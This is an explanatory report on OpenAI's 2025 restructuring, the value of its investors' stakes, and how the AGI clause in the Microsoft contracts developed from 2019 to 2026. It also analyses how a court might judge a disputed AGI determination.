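The restructuring of October 28, 2025 replaced these interests with ordinary stock. OpenAI says all its owners now hold the same type of stock, which rises in value with the company, without a cap. Microsoft received roughly 27% and the OpenAI Foundation, the former nonprofit, 26%. Current and former employees and the other investors held the remaining 47%.

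OpenAI valued the Foundation's 26% stake at about $130 billion, which implies about $500 billion for the whole company. Lazarus puts Microsoft's stake at about $135 billion, against more than $13 billion invested, so Microsoft had made roughly ten times its money on paper. The Foundation gave up its claim to everything above the caps. It also got a warrant, which entitles it to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years.

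OpenAI's valuation has risen a good deal since. Reuters' *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says* (2026) reported in November that SoftBank and MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, had joined the latest round. A few days later, 24/7 Wall St.'s *OpenAI Raises $15 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026), citing CNBC, put the total at $15 billion.

At that valuation, $5 billion is 0.4% of the company. If Khosla Ventures still owns more than that, its stake is worth more than the old cap would have allowed OpenAI to pay. How much the first investors gained from the change depends on how many shares they received for their capped interests. OpenAI has not published those terms, which may have been less favorable to holders already near their caps.

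Most of this wealth exists only on paper. A valuation is based on the price a few buyers paid for a small part of the company, and $15 billion buys 1.2% of a company worth $1.25 trillion. If everyone tried to sell at once, they would get much less. Valuations can also change quickly. Reuters reports that OpenAI first sought $1.5 trillion, so it accepted a price a sixth lower before the deal closed.

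The table separates the deals in which OpenAI got new money from those in which existing holders got cash.

| Date | Deal | Valuation | Who got the cash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | First round, including $50 million from Khosla Ventures | $1 billion | OpenAI |
| April 2023 | Tender offer, $300 million | $29 billion | Existing holders |
| Early 2024 | Employee share sale, delayed by the November crisis | About $86 billion | Employees |
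| October 2024 | Convertible notes, $6.6 billion | $157 billion | OpenAI |
| March 2025 | Round of up to $40 billion | $300 billion | OpenAI |
| October 2025 | Employee share sale, $6.6 billion | $500 billion | Current and former employees |
| March 2026 | Round of $122 billion | $852 billion | OpenAI |
| November 2026 | Round still open, $15 billion so far | $1.25 trillion | OpenAI |

OpenAI did not distribute a profit in any of these deals. New investors paid the employees who sold, and expected to make a profit themselves later. Early investors may have sold some of their stakes privately, but no public report describes OpenAI paying them a share of its earnings. Microsoft has received cash through contracts that give it a share of OpenAI's revenue, but it receives this as a business partner, not as a shareholder.

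A stock market listing would let the investors sell their stakes much more easily. CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* reports that OpenAI filed confidentially for one in 2026, when its valuation was $852 billion. Altman later said the listing wouldn't happen that year, according to The Information's *OpenAI's Next Round*. Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*, writes that the company now plans to go public in 2027 and needs the new money to cover its heavy infrastructure spending until then.

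### Did anyone take the warning literally?

One view is that OpenAI's warning was sincere and the investors got lucky. In 2019 OpenAI had no commercial product and hoped to build AGI before deciding how to earn money from it, so investors could well have lost everything. The later valuations don't disprove this, because risky investments sometimes succeed. They also skew the record, because reporters seek out the investors whose risky bets succeeded.

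On a cynical reading, the investors treated the boxed warning as an eccentric disclaimer and invested for the chance of a 100-times return. Khosla's failure to think about the board supports this reading, as do the buyers whose money went to employees instead of the mission. Khosla's apology letter is harder to explain this way, unless it was partly a show of modesty.

The funding conditions also count against the cynical view. Investors who thought the caps and the charity's priorities were only for show would have had no reason to hold back $20 billion until OpenAI changed its structure. By 2024 they evidently believed that OpenAI could do what it had warned of, and they wanted better terms.

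The most likely explanation is that the first investors believed the prediction of loss and ignored the advice about donations. They expected to lose their money, as people do when they bet at long odds, but they did not think of it as a gift. Khosla's unpublished letter to his own investors would be better evidence than anything he has said since, because he wrote it before he knew how the bet would turn out.

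## The board's power to declare AGI and what depended on it

Microsoft took a risk that OpenAI's other investors did not. It had paid for a license to OpenAI's technology as well as a share of future profits, and the license covered only what OpenAI built before it reached AGI. OpenAI's nonprofit board decided when OpenAI had reached AGI. If the board concluded that a new system was AGI, Microsoft would have no right to that system, however much it had spent helping OpenAI build it.

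OpenAI and Microsoft rewrote these terms several times between 2019 and 2026, changing who decided whether OpenAI had reached AGI, what the test was and how much Microsoft stood to lose. By September 2026, when OpenAI's president told reporters "Welcome to the AGI era," Microsoft's rights no longer depended on whether OpenAI had reached AGI.

### What Microsoft accepted in 2019

In July 2019 Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion in OpenAI, with an option on a second billion. Microsoft got a commercial license to OpenAI's technology and, as OpenAI (2019) announced, became its "exclusive cloud provider," so OpenAI would run its systems on Microsoft's Azure service. In the same announcement, quoted in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI said the obvious way to cover its costs was to build a product, "but that would mean changing our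 focus." It would instead license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" and let Microsoft sell them.

The contract uses the Charter's definition of AGI. The Verge's brief item on the trial exhibit, *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed*, quotes that definition but doesn't describe the procedure for applying it or the consequences. OpenAI's later statements are the main public evidence on both.

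The definition leaves much to judgment. "Most economically valuable work" could mean most jobs, most tasks, or most of what employers pay for. A system that did nearly all office work better than people but couldn't repair a boiler or lift a hospital patient might meet the definition if work were measured by total wages, but not if it were measured by the number of workers. It is also unclear whether the system would have to outperform the average worker or the best one.

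Microsoft had reasons to treat the cutoff as remote. GeekWire, which reviewed more than 200 court documents, found that Microsoft's leaders were mainly worried about Google in 2019. Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, wrote that he "got very, very worried" when he compared the two companies' ability to train models. Amy Hood, the finance chief, expected Microsoft to earn more from OpenAI's use of Azure than from a return on its investment. A limit that applied only after AGI would not reduce cloud sales before then. Harry Shum, who had led Microsoft's AI research, had visited OpenAI and reported seeing no "immediate breakthrough in AGI."

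Microsoft had other protections. According to an internal OpenAI memo from June 2019, it could veto "Major Decisions," such as a merger, a new corporate structure or a payout to the partners. Under the partnership agreement, these decisions needed the consent of limited partners who had contributed a majority of the limited partners' money, and Microsoft had contributed 85%. GeekWire's examples of Major Decisions do not include an AGI determination. As far as the public record shows, Microsoft could not block such a determination, even though it would end Microsoft's right to OpenAI's newest technology.

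### What the power was for

OpenAI's founders had wanted a small group to control their most powerful technology since before the company existed. In June 2015, according to The Verge's list of exhibits, Altman proposed that a foundation own the technology and use it "for the good of the world," with five people deciding the unclear cases. That October he described a planned safety board as the "second key" for releasing anything dangerous. In November he suggested bylaws requiring the board's consent to release technology that might compromise humanity's safety.

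The emails help explain why OpenAI later gave the decision on AGI to a charity's board rather than to its engineers or chief executive. The founders didn't want the people who built or paid for the system to be the only ones deciding what happened to it. However, Altman was writing about releasing technology, not licensing it, and the Microsoft deal was still four years away.

They also feared one party controlling AGI. In September 2017 Brockman and Sutskever told Musk that OpenAI's goal was "to avoid an AGI dictatorship," and that his terms would let him become the dictator. A large company with a permanent license to AGI would have raised a milder version of the same problem.

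OpenAI excluded AGI from the license so that it could sell its early technology to pay for research and still reserve the most important system for its mission. In October 2022, while OpenAI was negotiating another investment from Microsoft, Altman texted Musk that OpenAI had needed a great deal of capital but also had to preserve a way to "give the AGI to humanity." He was defending the capped-profit structure, but the exclusion served the same aim more directly, since a cap limits only what an investor earns, not how it can use the technology.

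GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020, is an example of how the license ordinarily worked. Altman told Musk that OpenAI had given Microsoft "a copy of GPT-3 to use in their own products" and that OpenAI remained free to offer the model too. If the board had later found that a successor was AGI, Microsoft could have kept using GPT-3 but would have had no right to a copy of the successor.

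Musk was not reassured. In May 2023 his lawyer arranged to inspect documents on OpenAI's structure and its relationship with Microsoft, and Musk explained in a text that he worried Microsoft would have "de facto control over AGI." His concern was valid, and the license terms didn't address it. OpenAI trained and ran its models on Microsoft's computers, so if the board had withheld AGI from Microsoft, OpenAI would still have needed somewhere to run it, and in 2023 no other company could have taken over quickly.

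### The board as judge

OpenAI explained the arrangement most clearly on its structure page in 2023. It wrote that "the board determines when we've attained AGI" and that such a system "is excluded from IP [intellectual property] licenses and other commercial terms with Microsoft" (quoted in Fortune, 2024). It added that those terms applied only to pre-AGI technology.

On this wording, the board decided alone. OpenAI didn't mention any role for Microsoft or outside experts, or any evidence the board had to consider. It also didn't explain how far the exclusion went. "Pre-AGI technology" could mean everything OpenAI made before a certain date, or everything below a certain level of ability. If the board declared a large model to be AGI in March and OpenAI released a small chatbot in June, Microsoft would lose the chatbot on the first reading but keep it on the second. GeekWire's summary, that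 a declaration would have cut Microsoft off from "future models," fits the first reading better.

OpenAI's board could judge whether the company had reached AGI only if it knew what the company had built, and the directors weren't always well informed. Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, two of the directors who later removed Altman, testified that they had no advance notice of ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 and learned of it from screenshots on social media. Toner said she was "used to the board not being very informed." Altman said that the board had been discussing a chat product for months and that ChatGPT was a research preview built on existing technology, but he acknowledged that he probably hadn't emailed the directors about the launch. ChatGPT was not close to AGI, but if the directors could miss a public launch, they could also have missed an important internal research result.

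The board could end Microsoft's rights, but it was also not fully independent of Microsoft, whose executives had a say in choosing directors. During the November 2023 crisis, while Altman was negotiating his return, he discussed possible directors with Nadella and Scott by text. Nadella answered "No" to one name, and Scott answered "Strong strong no" to another. GeekWire calls this a "shadow veto," which slightly overstates Microsoft's influence, because Larry Summers joined the board even though Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, thought him "too risky."

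The directors also had to consider how a declaration would affect OpenAI. Fortune wrote that once OpenAI reached AGI, everything would change "to OpenAI's advantage," since it would no longer have to share its best technology with its largest backer, Microsoft. The board's power to protect the mission could therefore also make OpenAI more valuable, and threatening to use it could win better terms from Microsoft. Outsiders would have found it hard to tell whether a declaration was sincere or made for commercial gain.

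OpenAI also had reasons not to declare AGI. It depended on Microsoft for computing power until it found other suppliers. Fortune also suggested that OpenAI might avoid the term AGI because it had become so loaded: "why freak people out?"

### The $100 billion test

In December 2024 The Information reported that the companies had agreed on a financial test for AGI in 2023. According to TechCrunch's summary of the report, which Willison quotes, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it had systems that could generate the maximum profits to which its earliest investors were entitled. That total was about $100 billion, according to documents OpenAI had given investors.

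The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes the $100 billion profit figure as an addition to the usual definition of AGI, so a system would have to outperform humans at most valuable work and also be capable of earning that profit. On that account, a profitable system that was only very good at selling advertisements would not have counted. People often shorten this to "AGI means $100 billion in profit," and Willison asks whether that is now the definition, but the reports support only the narrower version.

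The figure makes sense given the caps on investors' returns. If $100 billion was the most that OpenAI could owe its earliest investors, including Microsoft, then a system able to generate that much could pay them all in full. The test therefore protected Microsoft from losing access to the technology before OpenAI had the means to pay what Microsoft was due. A lender might define AGI this way, but it is a poor measure of whether a machine can do most human work.

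A system could easily meet one half of the test but not the other. Suppose OpenAI built a system that did most work better than people, but three rivals released similar systems in the same month and competition drove prices down to the cost of electricity. The board might sincerely conclude that AGI had arrived, but Microsoft could reply that its license continued because the system would never earn $100 billion. That would have defeated the purpose of the exclusion just when AGI had become cheap and widespread.

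OpenAI was also far from earning $100 billion in profit. The Decoder noted that it was losing money and didn't expect an annual profit until 2029. Its revenue in 2025, before any costs, was a little over $20 billion. However, the test was based on what systems were capable of generating, not what OpenAI had already earned, so someone would have had to make a forecast. The reports don't give a period for that forecast, so it's unclear whether a system that could earn $5 billion a year, and reach the total in 20 years, would have qualified.

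The profit test may not have limited the board at all. In June 2025, WIRED reported, citing anonymous sources, that the contract had two separate tests. The board could decide by itself that OpenAI had reached AGI as the Charter defined it. A second category, "sufficient AGI," dated from 2023 and depended on profits, and Microsoft had to agree that OpenAI had met that standard. If WIRED was right, the board kept its original power and the $100 billion figure belonged to a different provision. The Information's wording suggests otherwise, because "only when" means the board could not find AGI without the profits. OpenAI's public statement that the board decides is consistent with WIRED's version, but OpenAI might well have left an awkward condition out of a summary on its website. Neither company has published the 2023 agreement, which would show which account is correct.

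The Decoder reports that a source told The Information that Microsoft would get access to any technology OpenAI developed by 2030. Taken literally, "any technology" includes AGI, so the exclusion would have had no effect for most of the decade. The source may have been describing a term then under negotiation. The date gives this reading some support, since 2030 appears as a deadline in both of the later deals.

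### Bargaining in 2025

By 2025 each company could do the other serious harm. OpenAI needed Microsoft's consent to restructure, and billions of dollars from SoftBank depended on the restructuring. Michael Wetter, a Microsoft executive, testified that the approval rights from 2019 covered the restructuring. Microsoft had a great deal to lose if OpenAI's board declared AGI. Wetter later testified that the company's total spending related to OpenAI, including data centers, would be "upwards of $100 billion" by June 2026, GeekWire reported from the trial.

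OpenAI's own attempts to describe AGI complicated any decision to declare it. In July 2024, the company placed itself near the second level of a five-level scale of AI ability. According to WIRED's 2025 report, its researchers also wrote a paper titled *Five Levels of General AI Capabilities*, which OpenAI did not publish. Some of WIRED's sources thought that publishing it could have made AGI harder to declare. If OpenAI had described each level in detail and then declared AGI with a system that fell short of the upper levels, Microsoft could have cited the paper to dispute the declaration. OpenAI denied holding the paper back to protect its partnership with Microsoft, and the sources were anonymous, so the motive remains uncertain.

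Leaders of both companies publicly dismissed the term. Nadella said in February 2025 that claiming an AGI milestone for oneself was "nonsensical benchmark hacking," and in August Altman called AGI "not a super useful term," as The Decoder reported. Nadella's remark suited Microsoft, which kept its rights as long as nobody declared AGI. Altman's remark is harder to explain as a bargaining position, since OpenAI's main threat was to declare AGI.

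He may have meant it. In March 2025 OpenAI had written that it no longer expected AGI to arrive in a single moment, but expected a series of increasingly useful systems, with the first AGI "just one point" among them. That view of the technology is reasonable, but it is very awkward for a contract in which rights change on a particular day. If each model is only somewhat better than the last, any day chosen will seem arbitrary to whoever loses by it.

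A Reuters column, *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract*, argued that the secrecy of the terms and the sums involved made a contractual dispute "almost inevitable." The companies instead negotiated a memorandum of understanding, which they signed on September 11, 2025. They gave themselves 45 days to agree on final terms and closed the deal on October 28.

### The expert panel

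Under the new deal, OpenAI could still declare AGI, but an independent panel of experts would then have to verify the declaration. OpenAI's published summary is clear about this order, although GeekWire describes the panel as making the declaration itself. A panel that only verifies can't act until OpenAI makes a declaration, so it could have stopped OpenAI from declaring AGI too early but not from waiting too long.

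The summary also refers to a declaration "by OpenAI," whereas the 2023 structure page named the board. The summary doesn't specify whether the nonprofit, the new for-profit corporation or both would now make the decision.

Different terms depended on different events, and some didn't depend on AGI at all.

| Term in the October 2025 summary | When it would end |
|---|---|
| Microsoft's exclusive license, and Azure's exclusive right to host OpenAI's API | On AGI |
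| Limits on computing power if Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to build AGI | When OpenAI declared AGI |
| Revenue share | When the panel verified AGI |
| Microsoft's rights to research methods | When the panel verified AGI, or after 2030 if that came first |
| Microsoft's rights to models and products | After 2032, with or without AGI |

The API is the service that lets other companies build OpenAI's models into their software.

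The last row shows the most important change. In 2023 OpenAI had said publicly that AGI fell outside Microsoft's license. The license now included models made after AGI, subject to "appropriate safety guardrails" that the companies didn't describe. Microsoft no longer risked losing access to the technology it was paying for, at least until 2033.

Once the panel verified AGI, Microsoft would still have lost access to OpenAI's research, which OpenAI defined as the confidential methods used to develop its models. Microsoft would have kept its rights to the models' weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, and to the code for running them, so it could have continued to operate an AGI.

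OpenAI counted models intended only for internal use as research. On the published wording, if it had built an AGI, kept it inside the company and obtained the panel's verification, Microsoft would have had no right to that system. The nonprofit could therefore still have withheld AGI from Microsoft, but only if it withheld it from everyone else too.

The incentives were now more about money than technology. OpenAI would have gained from an early verification because it could have stopped sharing revenue and offered its API through other cloud companies. Based on its 2025 revenue, each percentage point of the share was worth more than $200 million a year. Microsoft had the opposite interest, except that a declaration would have lifted the limits on the computing power it could use to build AGI from OpenAI's technology. The companies had set those limits well above the size of the systems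 then used to train leading models.

The Decoder criticized the panel because the companies hadn't named its members or criteria, and because Altman and Nadella had made clear in a joint podcast that they shared neither a definition of AGI nor a timeline. It argued that AGI had become a label the two companies could apply or withdraw at their convenience. The criticism about members and criteria is fair, because nobody can assess a panel without knowing who is on it and what they are supposed to look for. The argument about the label is less convincing. Before October 2025, one party to the contract could apply the label by itself, at least by its own account. A panel made that harder, although two companies that wanted the same answer could presumably have found experts to give it.

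The panel's outside experts would have made a declaration more believable and protected the directors from pressure by employees or investors. But their job was to settle a commercial question between two companies. The decision was originally given to a charity's board so that it would consider what was good for humanity, and the public summary included no such duty for the experts.

### Two statements in 2026

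On February 27, 2026, the day OpenAI announced new funding and new partners, it published a joint statement with Microsoft to head off speculation about the two companies' relationship. The companies wrote that nothing announced that day changed the terms they had shared in October 2025. They specified that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for deciding whether OpenAI had met it both remained the same. This confirmed that a definition existed, but the companies did not reveal what it was.

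The terms lasted another two months. On April 27, the day the *Musk v. Altman* trial began, the companies announced an amended deal. Ars Technica's *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* (2026) reported that OpenAI could offer all its products on any cloud service, with Azure as its "primary cloud partner." Microsoft kept a non-exclusive license to OpenAI's models and products through 2032 and stopped sharing its own revenue with OpenAI. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030 at the same percentage, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress."

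Willison concluded from that last phrase that the AGI clause was dead. The Verge reported the same in *Microsoft and OpenAI’s famed AGI agreement is dead*, and GeekWire reported that the companies had removed the clause. The published terms support this conclusion, since exclusivity, which was to last until AGI, ended in April, and the revenue share now had a fixed end date instead of ending when the panel verified AGI. The terms that Willison quotes don't mention Microsoft's rights to research methods, the other item that had depended on the panel, so that part of the old arrangement could have survived.

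Microsoft lost its exclusive position, and Amazon moved quickly to offer OpenAI's models on its own cloud service. In return, Microsoft no longer had to worry about an AGI declaration it couldn't control. OpenAI could no longer end its payments early by declaring AGI, though the cap on total payments limited what this could cost, but it no longer had to persuade a panel in order to sell through other cloud companies.

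| Date | Who decided | Test | What depended on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2019 contract | The nonprofit's board, by OpenAI's later account | The Charter's definition | Microsoft's license covered only pre-AGI technology |
| 2023 agreement | The nonprofit's board; Microsoft reportedly had to agree on the profit test | The Charter's definition and, reportedly, the ability to generate about $100 billion in profit | AGI fell outside Microsoft's license and other commercial terms |
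| October 2025 deal | OpenAI, with verification by an expert panel | Not public | Exclusivity, revenue share and research rights, but not rights to models and products |
| February 2026 statement | As in October 2025 | As in October 2025 | As in October 2025 |
| April 2026 deal | Nobody | None | Apparently nothing; payments run through 2030 and the license through 2032 |

An expiry date, rather than the board's judgment, now determines whether Microsoft's license covers AGI. The license will cover a system that OpenAI builds in 2031, even if everyone agrees it is AGI, but will have expired by 2033, whatever the board thinks of a system built then. Dates are much easier to apply than a definition of intelligence, and neither side can manipulate them. But they have no connection to the danger or importance of the technology, which the founders had wanted the board to judge.

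### "Welcome to the AGI era"

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. At a press briefing, Greg Brockman, the company's president, came closer to announcing AGI than any OpenAI executive before him. He called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" but thought it "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era," according to a report in The New Stack quoted in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026). Asked whether Astra itself might mark AGI's arrival, he said, "I think it might be about this model" (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*).

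Brockman was firmer about his own opinion, saying "I think we're there," but he left readers to decide whether Astra qualified. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, gives OpenAI's definition of AGI as systems that are "generally smarter than humans." That is a looser standard than the Charter's, which depends on economically valuable work, and Brockman's answers don't show which one he meant.

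Astra could do a wide range of paid work. In OpenAI's demonstrations and examples, it formatted a legal contract, built a 3D game, laid out a circuit board and drafted a tax return. It also set new records on several scientific and medical evaluations. To apply the Charter's definition, someone would have to compare Astra with people across most kinds of valuable work. A launch briefing isn't suited to that comparison, and Brockman didn't attempt it.

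A reporter then asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring that it had achieved AGI. Brockman replied that the term was no longer tied to a contractual trigger and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept." His answer supports the view that the April deal had removed whatever was left of the clause, including anything about research methods.

Brockman also avoided the question of whether OpenAI's board had considered declaring AGI, and instead explained why a declaration would have no effect on the contracts. He was speaking as an executive, and according to OpenAI's earlier account, executives had never had the authority to make that decision.

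Siegler thinks AGI had become a marketing term and that OpenAI now had nothing to lose by using it. The timing is consistent with that view. A year earlier, the same remarks would have worried Microsoft's lawyers and perhaps its shareholders. Under the October 2025 terms, a formal declaration would have sent the question to the expert panel, with the revenue share at stake. By September 2026, neither company stood to lose money when Brockman told reporters that AGI had arrived. He may still have been sincere, since the April deal also freed him to state an opinion he might have held for some time.

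No formal determination by OpenAI's board appears to have followed in the three months after the launch.

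## Whether an AGI determination could be enforced or challenged

No court has decided whether OpenAI's board could have denied Microsoft access to a model by declaring it AGI. The board is not known to have tried, and since April 2026 a declaration would apparently change nothing in the Microsoft contracts. For almost seven years before that, a declaration could have deprived Microsoft of valuable rights, and the outcome of a lawsuit over it would have been hard to predict.

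A judge would have had to decide whether the definition of AGI was definite enough to apply, how much discretion the contract gave the board, and whether the board had used that discretion in good faith. Another state's law may govern the Microsoft contracts, but American courts treat these questions in broadly similar ways, so Delaware court decisions are a reasonable guide.

### Is the definition definite enough?

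A contract term is too indefinite to enforce if a judge can't tell from it whether anyone has broken the contract or what the remedy should be. Judges are reluctant to find a term too indefinite, especially in a deal both sides have relied on for years, and they routinely apply vague words such as "reasonable" and "material." The AGI definition is easy to apply to a pocket calculator, which doesn't meet it, or to a machine that does every paid job better than any person, which does, but the companies would have gone to court over a system between those extremes.

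If a judge found the definition of AGI unworkable, Microsoft would probably benefit, because the most likely remedy would be to strike the AGI exclusion and leave the rest of the license in force. OpenAI would object that it would never have granted the license without the exclusion. OpenAI therefore needed a court to find the definition workable, even though it had written the definition for a mission statement.

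To show that a system can "outperform" people, OpenAI would need trials in which people and the system did the same work and the graders didn't know which was which. The companies would first have to agree on which people to test and what counts as outperforming them. Suppose a model drafts a contract in two minutes for $1 and makes a serious mistake in one draft out of 50, while a lawyer takes a day, charges $2,000 and makes one in 200. The model is faster and cheaper but less reliable, and the definition doesn't rank these qualities. A judge might ask which draft customers would pay for, since the definition is about economic value. Customers could prefer the model's draft for an apartment lease and the lawyer's for a merger. The system would also have to do the work with little human help, because the definition requires it to be "highly autonomous."

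The contract's test requires a system to outperform humans at most work, but a Reuters column at one point describes it as outperforming "most humans." A system that outperformed nine out of ten accountants would still fail the contract's test if it could only do accounting.

Applying "most" also requires a way to add up different kinds of work. Imagine an economy in which desk workers are 40% of the workforce and earn 60% of all wages, and a model that outperforms people at nine-tenths of desk work and nothing else. The model qualifies if work is measured by wages, because it covers 54% of the total, but not if work is measured by number of workers, because it then covers only 36%. If competition from the model halves desk workers' wages, desk work falls to 43% of all wages and the model's share falls to 39%. The model then no longer qualifies by either measure, although it is as capable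 as before. A careful drafter would have specified the measure and the date of the figures.

Applying the phrase "economically valuable work" would require a list of work and a method of valuing it. Government wage statistics are the obvious starting point, but they leave out unpaid work such as raising children, and low pay doesn't prove that work has little value. Reuters also asks whether anyone could measure a system's performance if it hasn't been deployed, or if legal and ethical concerns slow its use. For example, a model might diagnose patients better than doctors in a trial even though no state allowed it to practice. A judge would count that work if relying on test results, but might not if relying on market value.

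The definition is still clear enough to rule out some claims. According to Futurism, summarizing a report in The Wall Street Journal, OpenAI executives discussed declaring AGI by releasing a coding agent better than an advanced human programmer. Programming is one occupation among hundreds, so that alone wouldn't meet the definition. If OpenAI argued that the agent could write software to do other jobs, it would have to show that the software did most of them better than people.

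### The board's discretion

If the contract left the AGI decision to the board, a judge could avoid much of this difficulty by reviewing the directors' conduct instead of deciding whether the model was AGI.

Whether an AGI determination could be challenged would depend heavily on the contract's exact wording. The contract might define AGI as whatever the board determines "in its sole discretion," require the determination to be reasonable, or define AGI without naming anyone to decide. In the last case, the board's view would only be OpenAI's position in the dispute, and a judge would decide after hearing expert witnesses. OpenAI's public statement that the board decides gave no standard for the decision.

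Courts have long experience with contracts that depend on one side's satisfaction. A person who commissions a portrait can usually reject it for any honest reason, because portraits are a matter of taste. A factory owner who orders a pump may need a reasonable ground to reject it, because anyone can test whether it works. Deciding whether AGI has been reached is more like judging the pump, since the definition concerns performance. A judge might therefore expect the board to be reasonable unless the contract clearly gave it more freedom.

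### What good faith would require

In *DV Realty Advisors v. Policemen's Annuity* (2013), the Delaware Supreme Court considered a partnership agreement that let the limited partners remove the general partner if they determined in good faith that this was necessary. They did so after the general partner failed to deliver audited accounts on time, and the court upheld the removal. It would have found bad faith only if the decision had been so unreasonable that nothing but bad faith could explain it.

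On that standard, a board that commissioned trials, heard Microsoft's objections and recorded its reasons would be hard to challenge successfully, even if many researchers disagreed with its conclusion. OpenAI's gain from the declaration would not be bad faith by itself, because Microsoft had agreed to a contract under which OpenAI would gain. But Microsoft would have a good case if the board declared AGI the day after talks between the companies broke down, and its minutes recorded discussion of cloud revenue but none of the model's abilities.

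Microsoft would also look for statements that contradicted the declaration. If OpenAI was telling customers that people had to check all of the model's work, it would struggle to argue in court that the model was highly autonomous. Reuters quotes Altman as saying on a podcast in late 2025 that "we built AGI" and that people hadn't really noticed. Microsoft could have used that remark to argue that OpenAI's leaders didn't take the definition seriously, although a podcast remark isn't a board decision.

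Even under a contract that gave OpenAI's board sole discretion, Microsoft could have sued under Delaware law if the board had used its power arbitrarily or as a pretext, because no agreement can remove the protection of the implied covenant. Willison quotes a 2023 joke by the columnist Matt Levine, who imagined the board sending investors their capped return and saying "bye," leaving them with "no legal recourse." That is nearly right for such a contract, but it leaves out the protection of the implied covenant.

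### How drug deals handle the same problem

Companies often make payments depend on an uncertain technical success. When a large drug company buys a small one, it may pay part of the price only if the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves the small company's drug before a certain date. Reuters contrasts the AGI clause with these deals. The FDA decides for its own reasons, and nobody can seriously dispute whether it has approved a drug.

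Even a clear trigger doesn't prevent every lawsuit. In 2010 Cephalon bought Ception Therapeutics for $250 million and promised up to $400 million more if regulators approved Ception's drug reslizumab for a disease of the esophagus. The approvals never came, and the former shareholders sued in *Himawan v. Cephalon*. They argued that Cephalon and Teva, which had since acquired Cephalon, had not made the commercially reasonable efforts the contract required. In 2024 the Delaware Court of Chancery ruled for the companies. Because the payments depended on regulators' approval, the court didn't have to judge the drug itself, though it still faced the difficult question of how hard a drug company should have tried.

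An AGI-style version of the reslizumab contract would have promised the money once the drug became "a highly effective medicine" and let Cephalon's own directors decide when that had happened. No sensible seller would accept such a term, but Microsoft accepted something similar in 2019, partly because its executives didn't expect the question of whether AGI had been achieved to arise. The Information reports that they had few reservations about the provision and that industry insiders regarded AGI as a fantasy.

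The drafters had no equivalent of the FDA to rely on for AGI, but they could have chosen a more concrete test, as investors in catastrophe bonds have done. These bonds pay investors for taking on an insurer's risk of a disaster. Reuters writes that after a 2008 hurricane, a reinsurer and its bondholders fought for five years over what the bonds covered, and that later bonds moved toward triggers such as the wind speed at a particular place. Precise triggers reduce disputes but sometimes give the wrong result. A storm can have high winds and do little damage, and a model could pass a fixed exam without being able to do most people's jobs.

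### One declaration under four sets of terms

Suppose OpenAI builds a model that does most office work better than professionals but can't do physical jobs. The board declares it AGI and refuses to give Microsoft a copy. Microsoft demands access, arguing that nurses, builders and cooks still outperform the model at their jobs.

The procedure under the 2019 contract isn't public, so we can only infer how a dispute would go. Microsoft would probably keep the older models and sue for the new one. If the contract made the board's decision final, Microsoft would have to prove bad faith and would probably lose, because the model is at least arguably AGI. Microsoft would have a much better chance if the contract left the question to a judge, since physical work is a large part of the economy.

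The most important ruling might be an early one, on Microsoft's request for a preliminary injunction ordering OpenAI to keep supplying the model until the case ended. Winning two years later would be worth much less, because the model would be out of date by then.

The 2023 terms are known only through reports, which describe two ways to trigger the clause. If the board relied on the Charter's definition, a dispute would go much as it would have in 2019. The board could instead declare "sufficient AGI," the standard based on the profits OpenAI's AI could generate for investors. The Decoder reports that the figure for Microsoft was $92 billion at the time and that Microsoft had to approve the method for making the determination.

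The right to approve a method is weaker than the right to approve the result, which WIRED had described Microsoft as having. Microsoft could refuse to accept a method for forecasting profits, but once it had accepted one, it could hardly object to an honest forecast. For example, the model might be expected to earn $150 billion if OpenAI kept half of the market and $60 billion if it kept a fifth. Microsoft could insist on the lower assumption, perhaps sincerely, and OpenAI would then have to allege bad faith in court.

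The Decoder and Futurism report that a finding of sufficient AGI would have ended Microsoft's exclusive rights, and Futurism adds that OpenAI could then have sold its products through other cloud companies. That leaves open whether Microsoft would have kept a non-exclusive license. The Decoder also cites a Wall Street Journal report that the contract barred Microsoft from developing its own AGI until 2030. If that restriction outlasted a declaration under the Charter's definition, Microsoft would have had no right to use OpenAI's AGI or build its own, and it would almost certainly have sued.

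Under the October 2025 terms, OpenAI's declaration of AGI would go to an expert panel. Microsoft would receive the model whatever the panel decided, because its license included models made after AGI. If the panel agreed with OpenAI, Microsoft would lose its exclusivity, its rights to research methods and its share of OpenAI's revenue. Reuters puts that share at about 20% and notes that ending it would greatly affect OpenAI's finances.

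The summary published by OpenAI and Microsoft doesn't include whether either company could appeal the panel's decision. Courts seldom reopen an expert's findings when a contract makes them binding, so Microsoft would probably have to challenge the process, for instance by proving that a panel member secretly owned OpenAI shares. OpenAI would face the same difficulty if the panel rejected its declaration.

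Under the terms OpenAI published in April 2026, declaring AGI would have no obvious effect, because Microsoft's license and OpenAI's payments now run to fixed dates. Microsoft would have nothing to sue over unless its rights to research methods still depended on AGI, and the published terms don't address whether they do. American courts generally won't settle a definition when no legal rights or obligations depend on it.

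A similar dispute could still arise between OpenAI and Amazon. Reuters, citing The Information, reported in early 2026 that a large part of Amazon's investment in OpenAI could depend on whether OpenAI went public or achieved AGI. If OpenAI would receive money for achieving AGI, Amazon would have a reason to dispute a declaration that it had done so. Reuters didn't report who would decide whether OpenAI had achieved AGI.

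### If the board declined to declare AGI

A refusal to declare AGI would have been harder to challenge than a declaration. Under the public wording, the board had the power to decide when OpenAI had reached AGI, but it had no deadline and no duty to consider the question. The Ception shareholders could at least sue over a promise to make reasonable efforts, but the published AGI terms contain no comparable promise.

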